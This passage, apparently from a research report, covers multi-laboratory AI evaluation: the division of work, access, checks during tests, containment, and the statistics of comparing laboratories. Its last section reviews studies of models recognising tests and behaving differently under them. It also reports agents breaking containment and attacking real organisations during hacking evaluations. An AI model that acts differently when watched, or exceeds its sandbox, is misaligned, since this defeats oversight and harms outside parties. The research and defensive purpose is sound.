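| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second exercise, Kenya's staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada likewise translated, graded and analysed answers without any recorded model runs, so national wealth doesn't fully explain how the work was divided.

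The reports may have left out roles that existed, and Canada or Kenya may have preferred to specialise. Three researchers coded the African projects independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't publish how often they had disagreed.

Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned with who has the authority to evaluate AI on their own terms. The division of work also limits what the exercises can show about measurement, because the ten institutes that took part in the network's work did not all test the same system. In the multilingual exercise, for example, only the repeat tests by Japan and Australia used separate set-ups.

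If the same institute writes the protocol, runs the main tests and analyses everybody's results, its mistakes will look like correct results, and other laboratories will appear to deviate from them. Organisers of proficiency tests avoid this by keeping their role separate from the participants'. A network with few experts may not be able to separate the roles fully, but it could at least have a second institute rerun some of the lead institute's tests and check its analysis. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would cost more, but the network could compare results from more laboratories.

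### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons not to give every laboratory everything it asks for. A model's weights are very valuable to a competitor or a hostile government, and each additional copy can be stolen. Logs may contain customers' private information. Tests of weapons knowledge produce text that should not circulate widely. Even the September letter allows limits that protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.

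Outside testing also takes up company staff time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, thanks company employees for their substantial effort on a process that had no established template. METR got more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. So a willing company can give outside testers serious access and still protect confidential information.

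The industry's position is more cautious. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add methodological independence and supply missing expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". It is reasonable to match the depth of access to the question, since a laboratory doesn't need a model's weights to run a multiple-choice test, but it is a problem that the company usually decides what is appropriate.

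Short deadlines are harder to justify on security grounds, because a laboratory that can keep secrets for four days can probably keep them for twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Developers want to release before their competitors do, and delays cost them money. A coordinating body should therefore agree on access and dates with the developer well before the model exists, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

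### Legal duties on outside testers

The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the Act's accompanying code of practice, however, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They are excused if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

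The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important. Under a strict definition, few laboratories would qualify and more developers could say that none was available, while a loose one would admit almost any consultancy. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the question and published its report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has since used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask for experts' views on embedded evaluations.

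California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Under the 2025 version of the bill, auditors would have had to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and the public could have reported misconduct to that agency. A register shows who is working as an auditor and records complaints, but enrolment is a much weaker test than accreditation because nobody watches the auditor work.

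The White House accord of September 2026 imposes no legal duty. The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could plausibly keep this promise by hiring a firm to review its procedures, without letting anyone test a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. An accord that lets companies pick their own assessors carries some of that risk.

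### Checks while the test is running

Qualification shows what a laboratory could do on the day it was examined. The coordinating body also needs to catch faults during the real test, while there is still time to repeat part of it.

Each laboratory should begin with a trial run of perhaps ten tasks, including some with the frozen reference model. It then sends its full records to the coordinating body and waits for approval before continuing. This takes about a day, but it can catch errors, such as a wrong token limit, that would otherwise affect thousands of runs. A laboratory that has only four days with a model will be tempted to skip the trial, so the protocol should make it compulsory.

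Once the main test starts, central reviewers should read a random sample of the logs every day, as well as any run with an unusual score, length or error message. They need a larger random sample to find rarer faults. If a fault affects 5% of runs, 60 randomly chosen logs will include at least one affected run 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it affects only 1% of runs, the chance falls to 45%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of finding the fault, because reviewers may not recognise it. Even if a program searches all the logs for known faults, people have to read some of them to discover new ones.

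Blind duplicates check whether a laboratory gets the same answer twice when it doesn't know that it should. The coordinating body supplies one model under two names, or puts the same transcript into two batches. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the laboratory runs each supposed model five times. The two averages should then differ by less than

2 × 1.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 points

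about 95% of the time. A larger gap may mean that something changed between the batches, such as the software or the grader. The laboratory must not know about the duplicate, because otherwise it might rerun the second batch until the numbers matched.

The coordinating body can also use duplicate transcripts to test whether expectations affect human graders. Suppose one copy has the name of a famous model and the other has a neutral label. If the grades differ, this suggests that graders are responding to the name. The coordinating body would have to alternate the labels over many transcripts to separate this effect from chance.

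Tests of agents also need a containment check. Before an agent starts, somebody who didn't build the test environment should confirm from inside it that the agent can reach only the addresses the protocol allows. They should repeat the check after every change to the set-up, since fixing a failed download may also open a route to the public internet. Monitoring should continue during the run, with an alarm that alerts someone who can switch the agent off.

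The protocol also needs stopping rules that the laboratories agree on in advance. Any contact with an outside system that the protocol doesn't allow should stop the run at once. If a laboratory's result for the reference model falls outside its limits, that laboratory should stop testing until it finds the reason. A laboratory should never stop because of the score of the system under test, since ending runs when the score looks right and continuing when it looks wrong will bias the result even if each run is sound. Whoever can stop a test should be free of pressure to finish before the product launch.

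### One supplier, many laboratories

Containment failed in several tests in 2026, and people outside the tests, who had not consented, bore some of the consequences. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

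Several of the misconfigured tests in 2026 involved the same contractor. Realistic environments for hacking tests are difficult to build and few companies do it well, so a laboratory with little time will buy one that others already use. A fault in the supplier's work then reaches every customer, and each may assume that another has checked it.

Sharing a test environment lowers the chance that at least one laboratory has a fault, but raises the chance that they all do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five laboratories are to run a test and each environment built for it has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If each laboratory builds its own and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one has a fault is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and the chance that all five do is about 3 in a billion. If they share one environment, both chances are 2%.

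A shared supplier may make faults rarer, especially if it is better at the work than the laboratories would be. But it also makes them harder to find, because a fault in the common environment is part of δ in ISO's sum. If the fault lets agents reach the internet, the shared supplier multiplies the harm, because five laboratories repeat the same accident.

The coordinating body should ask each laboratory where its environment, scaffold, grader and computing services come from, and record which of these the laboratories share. At least one laboratory should use an environment from a different source, even if the others prefer the common one. Someone other than the supplier should inspect each shared component. The coordinating body also needs the power to halt every test that uses a component as soon as one laboratory reports a fault in it. Contracts should require suppliers to report faults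 directly to the coordinating body, because the laboratory where a fault first appears may not know who else is using the component.

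## Comparing the results from different laboratories

Two sound laboratories will rarely report the same score, so the coordinating body has to decide which differences need an explanation and how precise a combined result is.

### Splitting up the variation

For comparing laboratories, ISO shortens its sum for a single result to

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

The general mean *m*, the average over all laboratories that use the method, combines the true value μ and the method's bias δ, because comparing laboratories can't separate them. As before, *B* is the laboratory's own bias and *e* is random error.

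Variances are squared standard deviations, and the variances of independent effects add up. The repeatability variance is the average variance between runs within one laboratory. The between-laboratory variance shows how much *B* differs from one laboratory to another. Together they make up the variance between single runs at different laboratories:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

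If each laboratory makes *n* runs, the coordinating body can estimate the between-laboratory variance by taking the variance of the laboratories' averages and subtracting the repeatability variance divided by *n*. The subtraction is needed because the averages of identical laboratories would still differ a little by chance.

Suppose four laboratories, A to D, each test a frozen reference model five times. Their average scores are 62.6%, 61.3%, 57.1% and 62.9%, and runs at the same laboratory have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Laboratory C then fixes one fault, a length limit that was cutting off the model's answers, and its average rises to 62.1%.

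| | Before C's repair | After C's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the four averages | 7.16 | 0.49 |
| Repeatability variance ÷ 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Between-laboratory standard deviation | 2.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Reproducibility standard deviation | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Largest gap to expect between single runs at two laboratories (95%) | 8.4 points | 4.2 points |

The fault at laboratory C doubled the reproducibility standard deviation, so publishing the first figure would have made the test look far less reliable than it was. This is why ISO tells analysts to look for a technical explanation of odd results before calculating the final variances. Its method also assumes that results are continuous and roughly normally distributed. Percentage scores over hundreds of questions are close enough to this, except near 0% or 100%.

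### Scoring each laboratory

Proficiency tests turn each laboratory's difference from the assigned value into a score. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for chemical measurement, explains the main scores, which all divide the difference by a measure of how large a difference is tolerable. In the table, σ is the spread that the coordinating body allows, and *u* and *u*ₐ are the standard uncertainties of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. *U* and *U*ₐ are the expanded uncertainties, usually twice the standard ones, which cover about 95% of likely values.

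| Score | Divide the difference by | When to use it | Laboratory C before its repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | σ | Every laboratory has to meet the same requirement | −3.3 |
| *z*′ | √(σ² + *u*ₐ²) | As for *z*, but *u*ₐ is more than 0.3σ | Not needed |
| Zeta (ζ) | √(*u*² + *u*ₐ²) | Laboratories report uncertainties, and these need checking too | −5.3 |
| *E*ₙ | √(*U*² + *U*ₐ²) | Laboratories report expanded uncertainties, as calibration laboratories often do | −2.6 |

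C's scores are based on an allowed spread of 1.5 points, an assigned value of 62.0% with an uncertainty of 0.4, and an uncertainty of 0.84 for C's own average. For *z*, *z*′ and zeta, an absolute value of up to 2 is acceptable, between 2 and 3 is a warning, and 3 or more is unacceptable. The limit for *E*ₙ is 1, and C fails on all four scores.

If C had claimed an uncertainty of 3 points, however, its zeta score would have been an acceptable −1.6, although its *z* score would still have been −3.3. A laboratory can pass on zeta by honestly reporting a large uncertainty, even if its results are too imprecise to be useful. The coordinating body should therefore calculate both scores when laboratories state their own uncertainties.

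It also has to choose σ sensibly. ISO's standard on the statistics of proficiency tests (ISO, 2022) lists several sources for σ, including expert judgement, earlier rounds and the results of the current round. With few laboratories, the current round is a poor source because one laboratory's error can greatly inflate σ. C's error raises the standard deviation of the four original averages to 2.7 points. C is 3.9 points below their mean, so its *z* score would be −1.4, which is acceptable.

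### The pilot's mathematics scores

The three institutes in the 2024 pilot first scored Llama-3.1 405B at 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% on GSM8K, a standard deviation of 3.4 points. After Singapore corrected its score from 89.9% to 96.2%, the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points. Both standard deviations include some random error, because the institutes published only one score each.

Grubbs' test, a standard outlier test that ISO describes, would not have caught Singapore's mistake. It divides the most extreme laboratory's distance from the mean by the standard deviation. Singapore's first score gives 1.12, below ISO's critical value of 1.155 for three laboratories. With only three laboratories, the ratio can never exceed 2/√3, which is also about 1.155, so the test is practically useless.

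After the correction, the American score was still 1.6 points above the British one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave margins of ±0.5 for the American score and ±0.6 for the British score, without defining them. If they are standard errors, then

ζ = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.05

which is just inside the warning range. Neither score is an assigned value, but the same formula works for two independent results.

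The margins are probably standard errors. For a score *p* on *N* independent questions, the binomial standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). If both teams ran all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's usual test set, the standard error would be 0.51 points for the American score and 0.61 for the British one. Margins for a 95% confidence interval would be about twice as large.

With these less rounded errors, zeta falls to 2.0, on the edge of the acceptable range. The American and British scores are also the furthest apart of the three. If three equally precise laboratories really agreed and their errors were independent, the largest of the three gaps would reach a zeta of 2.05 or more about one time in ten. On this evidence alone, the gap is a reason to check the transcripts, but it doesn't show that anything was wrong.

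### Comparing answers question by question

The zeta calculation is approximate because it assumes that each laboratory drew its own random questions. Both laboratories used the same test, so a question that is hard for the model in London is probably hard for it in Washington too. This shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the true uncertainty of the difference is usually smaller than the calculated value.

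Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar questions. The binomial error is meant for generalized accuracy. To find out whether two laboratories ran the same test in the same way, the coordinating body needs only their results on the fixed set.

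A paired comparison uses the result on each question. The pilot's published scores don't show how many questions the system got wrong at both laboratories, so the table gives two invented examples that fit the scores.

| | Mostly different mistakes | Mostly the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 1,205 | 1,242 |
| Right only in the American run | 66 | 29 |
| Right only in the British run | 45 | 8 |
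| Wrong in both runs | 3 | 40 |
| American score | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| British score | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.80 points | 0.46 points |
| Difference ÷ standard error | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Only the questions with different results bear on the gap. If *a* questions were right only in the American run and *b* only in the British run, the standard error of the difference is

√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*N*) / *N*

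If the two runs made mostly different mistakes, the paired result is close to the zeta score, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. If they made mostly the same mistakes, chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand. The coordinating body should then look for a cause, starting with the 29 questions that only the American run got right. One possible cause is that the British team did not use the worked examples that the other two teams shared.

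The second column is more plausible for two runs of one model, though only the logs could confirm this. Most evaluators should have the data for a paired comparison, since *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls unpaired designs uncommon in AI evaluation. But the laboratories have to send in their results for each question, with matching question numbers, because nobody can recover the pairs from two overall percentages.

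If each laboratory runs every question several times, the analyst can average the repeats for each question and compare those averages across laboratories. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this approach to check whether ending a test early changes its result. It pairs each question's average in a full run of 2,000 trials with its average in a shortened run, then pools the differences from several experiments. The same procedure would work for comparing two laboratories instead of two run lengths.

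### Separating the effects of task, model and laboratory

Pairing is simple with one AI model and two laboratories. With several of each and unequal numbers of runs, a hierarchical statistical model can estimate all the effects together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework for this, with software to run it. Its example groups repeated attempts by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain, such as coding or reasoning, for each of several AI models.

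Laboratories are not a level in that example, but an analyst could add them. For the probability *p* that a model succeeds at a task in a given laboratory, the equation might be

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the task + effect of the laboratory + extra effect of that laboratory on that model

The left-hand side converts a probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit, so the equation can't predict a score above 100%. The last term is needed because a fault can affect models differently, as laboratory C's length limit did.

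The model treats laboratory effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates the width of that distribution from the data. It then moves each laboratory's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the laboratory has few runs. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the true laboratory effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and single runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a laboratory scores 4 points above average in one run, the best estimate of its effect is 1.2 points, because most of the difference was probably luck. If it averages 4 points above over five runs, the best estimate is 2.8 points.

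Similar reasoning applies to a combined score, which the largest group of questions can dominate. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. A plain average over all the answers comes to about 78%, because there were so many more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate lay midway between the two scores, which is the better figure only if coding and reasoning should count equally.

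The laboratory with the most runs can dominate in the same way. ISO's formula for unequal numbers of runs gives each laboratory a weight of 1 divided by (between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance ÷ number of runs). With the standard deviations above, a laboratory with 20 runs gets less than twice the weight of a laboratory with two, because extra runs reduce a laboratory's random error but not its bias.

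Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work better than simpler methods when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. The methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates and could lead to false claims that models differed. In the test of agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. However, partial pooling makes estimates more stable by design, so their stability doesn't show that they are more accurate.

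Luettgau and colleagues recommend comparing two models by their 95% intervals. They conclude that the models differ if the intervals don't overlap, that the result is inconclusive if they overlap partly, and that the models perform equally well if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. The last rule needs care, because an interval can be wide just because there were few runs. A laboratory that tried ten questions might have an interval from 55% to 95%, which could contain another laboratory's narrower interval without showing that the two results agree. It's safer to estimate the difference between the results and say in advance how small it must be to count as agreement.

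The analyst also has to choose a prior, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains strongly favours small values. An analyst who used the same prior for the spread between laboratories, on a test with scores near 95%, would be assuming that the standard deviation between laboratories was almost certainly below 1 point. Data from only three laboratories might not overturn that assumption, although data from thirty could.

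### How many laboratories and how many runs

Three laboratories provide only two independent pieces of information about how much laboratories differ. The pilot's corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but the usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points, which includes the 3.4 points from before the correction. The three corrected scores are close together, but they are not enough evidence to conclude that a fourth laboratory's score would be close too.

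ISO gives planning figures for larger studies in an annex kept in the December 2025 edition. The table shows how close an estimated standard deviation will be to the true one, with 95% probability, if the reproducibility standard deviation is twice the repeatability standard deviation. The row for three laboratories comes from ISO's formula, which is rough for so few.

| Laboratories | Repeatability, 2 runs each | Repeatability, 4 runs each | Reproducibility, 2 runs each | Reproducibility, 4 runs each |
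|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±80% | ±46% | ±86% | ±80% |
| 5 | ±62% | ±36% | ±61% | ±57% |
| 10 | ±44% | ±25% | ±41% | ±38% |
| 20 | ±31% | ±18% | ±28% | ±26% |
| 40 | ±22% | ±13% | ±20% | ±18% |

Extra runs greatly improve the estimate of repeatability but hardly improve the estimate of reproducibility or the precision of the combined score, which both depend mainly on the number of laboratories. With a standard deviation of 1 point between laboratories and 1.5 between runs, three laboratories with 100 runs each would give an average with a standard error of 0.58 points. Twelve laboratories with one run each would give 0.52, from 12 runs instead of 300. Each laboratory still needs at least two runs to estimate repeatability.

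Ten laboratories with four runs each seem a reasonable minimum for a rough estimate of reproducibility, and twenty laboratories would be much better. The international network has ten members, so it could just reach the minimum if they all ran the same test separately. They haven't done this in the network's joint exercises so far.

Testing more models at the same three laboratories shows in more detail how those three differ, and whether they differ by the same amount on every model, but it provides little information about a fourth. Having so few laboratories is less of a drawback if they are the only ones that matter, for instance because a government will rely on no others. The coordinating body can then check each one against a reference item and correct any faults it finds.

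### Rare failures and when to pool runs

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as an agent deleting its user's files. A laboratory may run the test many times and see none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
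|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even the last row may not be reassuring, because a system that handles a million tasks a day with a failure rate of 0.1% will fail on a thousand of them.

Pooling runs from several laboratories can lower the upper bound on the failure rate. If five laboratories each see no failures in 200 runs, each can claim an upper bound of about 1.5%, while the pooled 1,000 runs give 0.3%. But the pooled bound is valid only if the laboratories tested the same version of the system under the same protocol and used the same definition of a failure. They should also agree to pool before they see the results, and include every run, so that no laboratory can leave out an unfavourable batch.

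The runs must also be independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios with 50 attempts each, and the system either always fails in a given scenario or never does, the laboratories have made only 20 independent observations. The bound is then 13.9% rather than 0.3%. Most cases will fall between these extremes, but analysts can't tell where from data with no failures, so they have to judge from similar tests in which failures were more common. New scenarios will usually help more than further repeats.

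Missed failures weaken the bound as well. If a grader misses half of all failures, as the automated grader did for one model in the Japanese tests, 1,000 runs with no recorded failures give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. Before laboratories pool their results, each should show that it can detect failures in transcripts known to contain them.

If some laboratories see failures, the coordinating body should compare the laboratories before pooling their runs. Suppose four laboratories see no failures in 200 runs each and a fifth sees six. The pooled rate is 0.6%, but the fifth laboratory's rate is 3%. If all five had the same true rate, the chance of all six failures occurring at one laboratory would be about 1 in 3,000. The fifth laboratory may have a faulty environment, or its staff may have found a way to provoke a failure that the others missed. Until the laboratories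 know which, they should report the 3% separately, because an average over all five would hide it.

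## How AI systems recognise and respond to tests

Some AI systems can tell when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. Researchers often discuss these findings together as "evaluation awareness", but the phrase covers four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system can tell tests from real use when somebody asks | It sorts labelled transcripts better than chance |
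| It notices a test unprompted | Its reasoning mentions a test, or its internal activity differs between tests and real use |
| Noticing changes its behaviour | Its behaviour shifts when researchers change only whether it recognises a test |
| The change is strategic | It chooses its behaviour for the effect on the test's outcome |

A model might be very good at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked, but never consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work. It might also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

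### Sorting transcripts on request

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. People scored about 0.92 overall, as Devbunova (2026) notes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

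Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and twelve newer models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher than that company's older models, although Anthropic's newest was also its largest.

The choice of transcripts affects these scores. Every model that Li and colleagues tested rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The model in the conversation explained 11% of the variation in ratings, so a study that drew its real conversations mostly from Claude would make tests look easier to recognise.

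The wording of the question also affects the answer. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. When asked about the motive for the task, it almost never said the aim was to measure performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a benchmark. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a useful task.

Some models mainly recognise the layout of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models 500 of the chats from the 2025 study. The best score at recognising tests was 0.714, and 24 models beat chance. The team then used Devbunova's set of prompts, in which some real users' questions look like exam questions and some test items look like chat, so layout no longer reveals the purpose. The best score fell to 0.622, and a version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676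 to 0.508, close to chance.

Li and colleagues think direct questioning gives an upper limit on recognition, since a model that can't sort transcripts when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Noticing a test unprompted

The simplest evidence of unprompted recognition is a remark in the model's reasoning, such as "this appears to be a test". These remarks are rare in many settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs testing whether it would secretly work against its instructions.

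The rate of evaluation awareness can rise during training. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, it rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run (discussed in a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues. Yet *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% for the same model in behavioural audits. Each rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tests, so laboratories can't compare rates from different sets.

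The network's third joint exercise incidentally found cases in which an agent appeared aware that it was in a simulation. Seah and colleagues report at least two such cases in English for Model A and at least five for Model B, or at least 1.3% and 3.2% of the 156 English tasks given to each agent. They attribute much of this, but not all, to the design of the simulated tools. One agent, told to create a fake identity and apply for a Social Security number, did so and described the task as an exercise, then advised using such simulations responsibly. Recognising the test may have made this agent look more dangerous than it would be in real use.

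Researchers can also use probes to look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated real chats from items in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

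However, a prompt's layout can cause a probe to misclassify it. Devbunova trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual chats, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe classified 94.5% of real users' questions as tests after they were rewritten in a benchmark's layout, and it missed every test item written as casual conversation.

After Devbunova trained the probe on both layouts for both purposes, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten questions and identified all the conversational test items. This suggests that the model's activity contains information about purpose as well as layout. But the new probe's training and test prompts came from the same sources, so it may partly have learned to tell those sources apart.

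### Why stated recognition is an incomplete count

Counting a model's statements that it is being tested is easy, but it misses any recognition the model doesn't mention. In Heidari and colleagues' study, at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of recognition. The correlation between the statements and the probe's readings was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random internal direction did better than the probe. At least one of the two measures must be missing something, but it is hard to say which without an independent record of what a model recognised.

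One way to get such a record is to train a model to give a visible sign when it takes a situation to be a test. Hua and colleagues trained models to believe that they should add type hints, labels that describe the data in a program, whenever they are evaluated. Extra type hints then reveal recognition even if the model doesn't mention it. According to *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, when these models could reason first and recognised a test, they nearly always stated that they had. When told to answer immediately, they often added the hints without stating that they were being tested. Counting such statements may therefore measure recognition fairly well in a model that reasons at length, but badly in one that doesn't.

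*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the model produces a marker when it perceives a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also evaluate deployed models.

Outside laboratories may see only a summary of a model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs that the model recognised the test in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt was an attempt at manipulation, appeared in 53% of the full texts and 29% of the summaries. Two laboratories could therefore report rates that differ by about a factor of two because one had the full text and the other had only a summary.

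The number of runs also matters. In Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, about 97% of prompts drew a statement about being tested at least once in 100 attempts. A prompt that draws such a statement in only 3.5% of runs has about a 97% chance of drawing at least one in 100 attempts, since 1 − 0.965¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. A laboratory that ran such prompts once each would find no statement for most of them and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't recognise them as tests.

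A laboratory can overestimate how often a model recognises tests. A model may write that the user is "testing my boundaries" when it suspects a real person of trying to misuse it. Some graders count this as recognising a test, although the model could be correctly describing ordinary use. A laboratory should therefore publish the grader's definition of test recognition along with the rate.

### Implausible tasks and repeated phrases

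Sceptics offer two simpler explanations for these statements. A model may be reacting to a task that makes little sense, or repeating phrases it learned in training.

There is good evidence that implausible tasks help models recognise tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open models in scenarios where an agent might act against its employer. Recognition depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the surrounding scenario. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated recognition, even in capable models.

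Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used 2,587 pairs of nearly identical harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a believable web address and the other an obviously fictional one. The fictional address made models more likely to recognise the test, but recognition also occurred without it. For QwQ-32B, 43% of the inputs that produced signs of recognition came from the believable versions.

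If a model behaves differently because a task looks absurd, the test result can still mislead, since the model may not behave that way when a real user asks for something similar. But the difference would not show that the model was trying to deceive its evaluators.

Evidence that models can learn to mention tests by copying their training data comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developer released versions from each stage of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* ran the same 444 harmful prompts eight times at every stage. After the initial training on large amounts of text, only about 1.2% of the model's reasoning texts mentioned a test. The rate was much higher after the model was trained on example answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of safety prompts, 21% of those example answers mentioned a test, so OLMo 3 probably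 copied much of the habit from them.

A later training stage used reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and favours those that score well. During this stage, the rate rose to about 1.5 times its starting level on average. Copying doesn't easily explain this rise, because the model was learning from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning might still have made the model more likely to use phrases it had copied earlier.

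Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also found a marked increase in such statements after reinforcement learning. The OLMo study found a sharp drop during the intermediate stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, while Feng and colleagues found little change.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

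The OLMo study also describes work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute on tests with harmful requests. Open models said they recognised the test in about 3–6% of runs, and refused the request 3–18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if recognition caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 percentage point, using the highest figures (6% of runs and 18 points). Models that recognised the test without saying so could add to the effect, but counting statements can't show by how much.

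Recognition may not have caused even that difference, because blatantly harmful prompts are likely to produce both refusals and remarks about tests. The OLMo study controlled for this by comparing runs of the same prompt with and without such a remark. The difference in refusals then varied a lot between training stages. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the results were noisy.

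Experiments that change the framing of a request give better evidence about cause. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. A model that behaved well only for evaluators should have responded differently to these two introductions. Both introductions may simply have made the models more cautious.

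Telling a model that a situation was hypothetical had the opposite effect in some cases. Qwen2 7B's compliance rate rose by 30 percentage points, though most models changed much less. Of the 140 combinations of model and introduction, 21 showed a statistically significant effect. An automated grader detected all 21, but a simple search for refusal phrases detected only one, so a laboratory's choice of grader could determine whether it detects a change.

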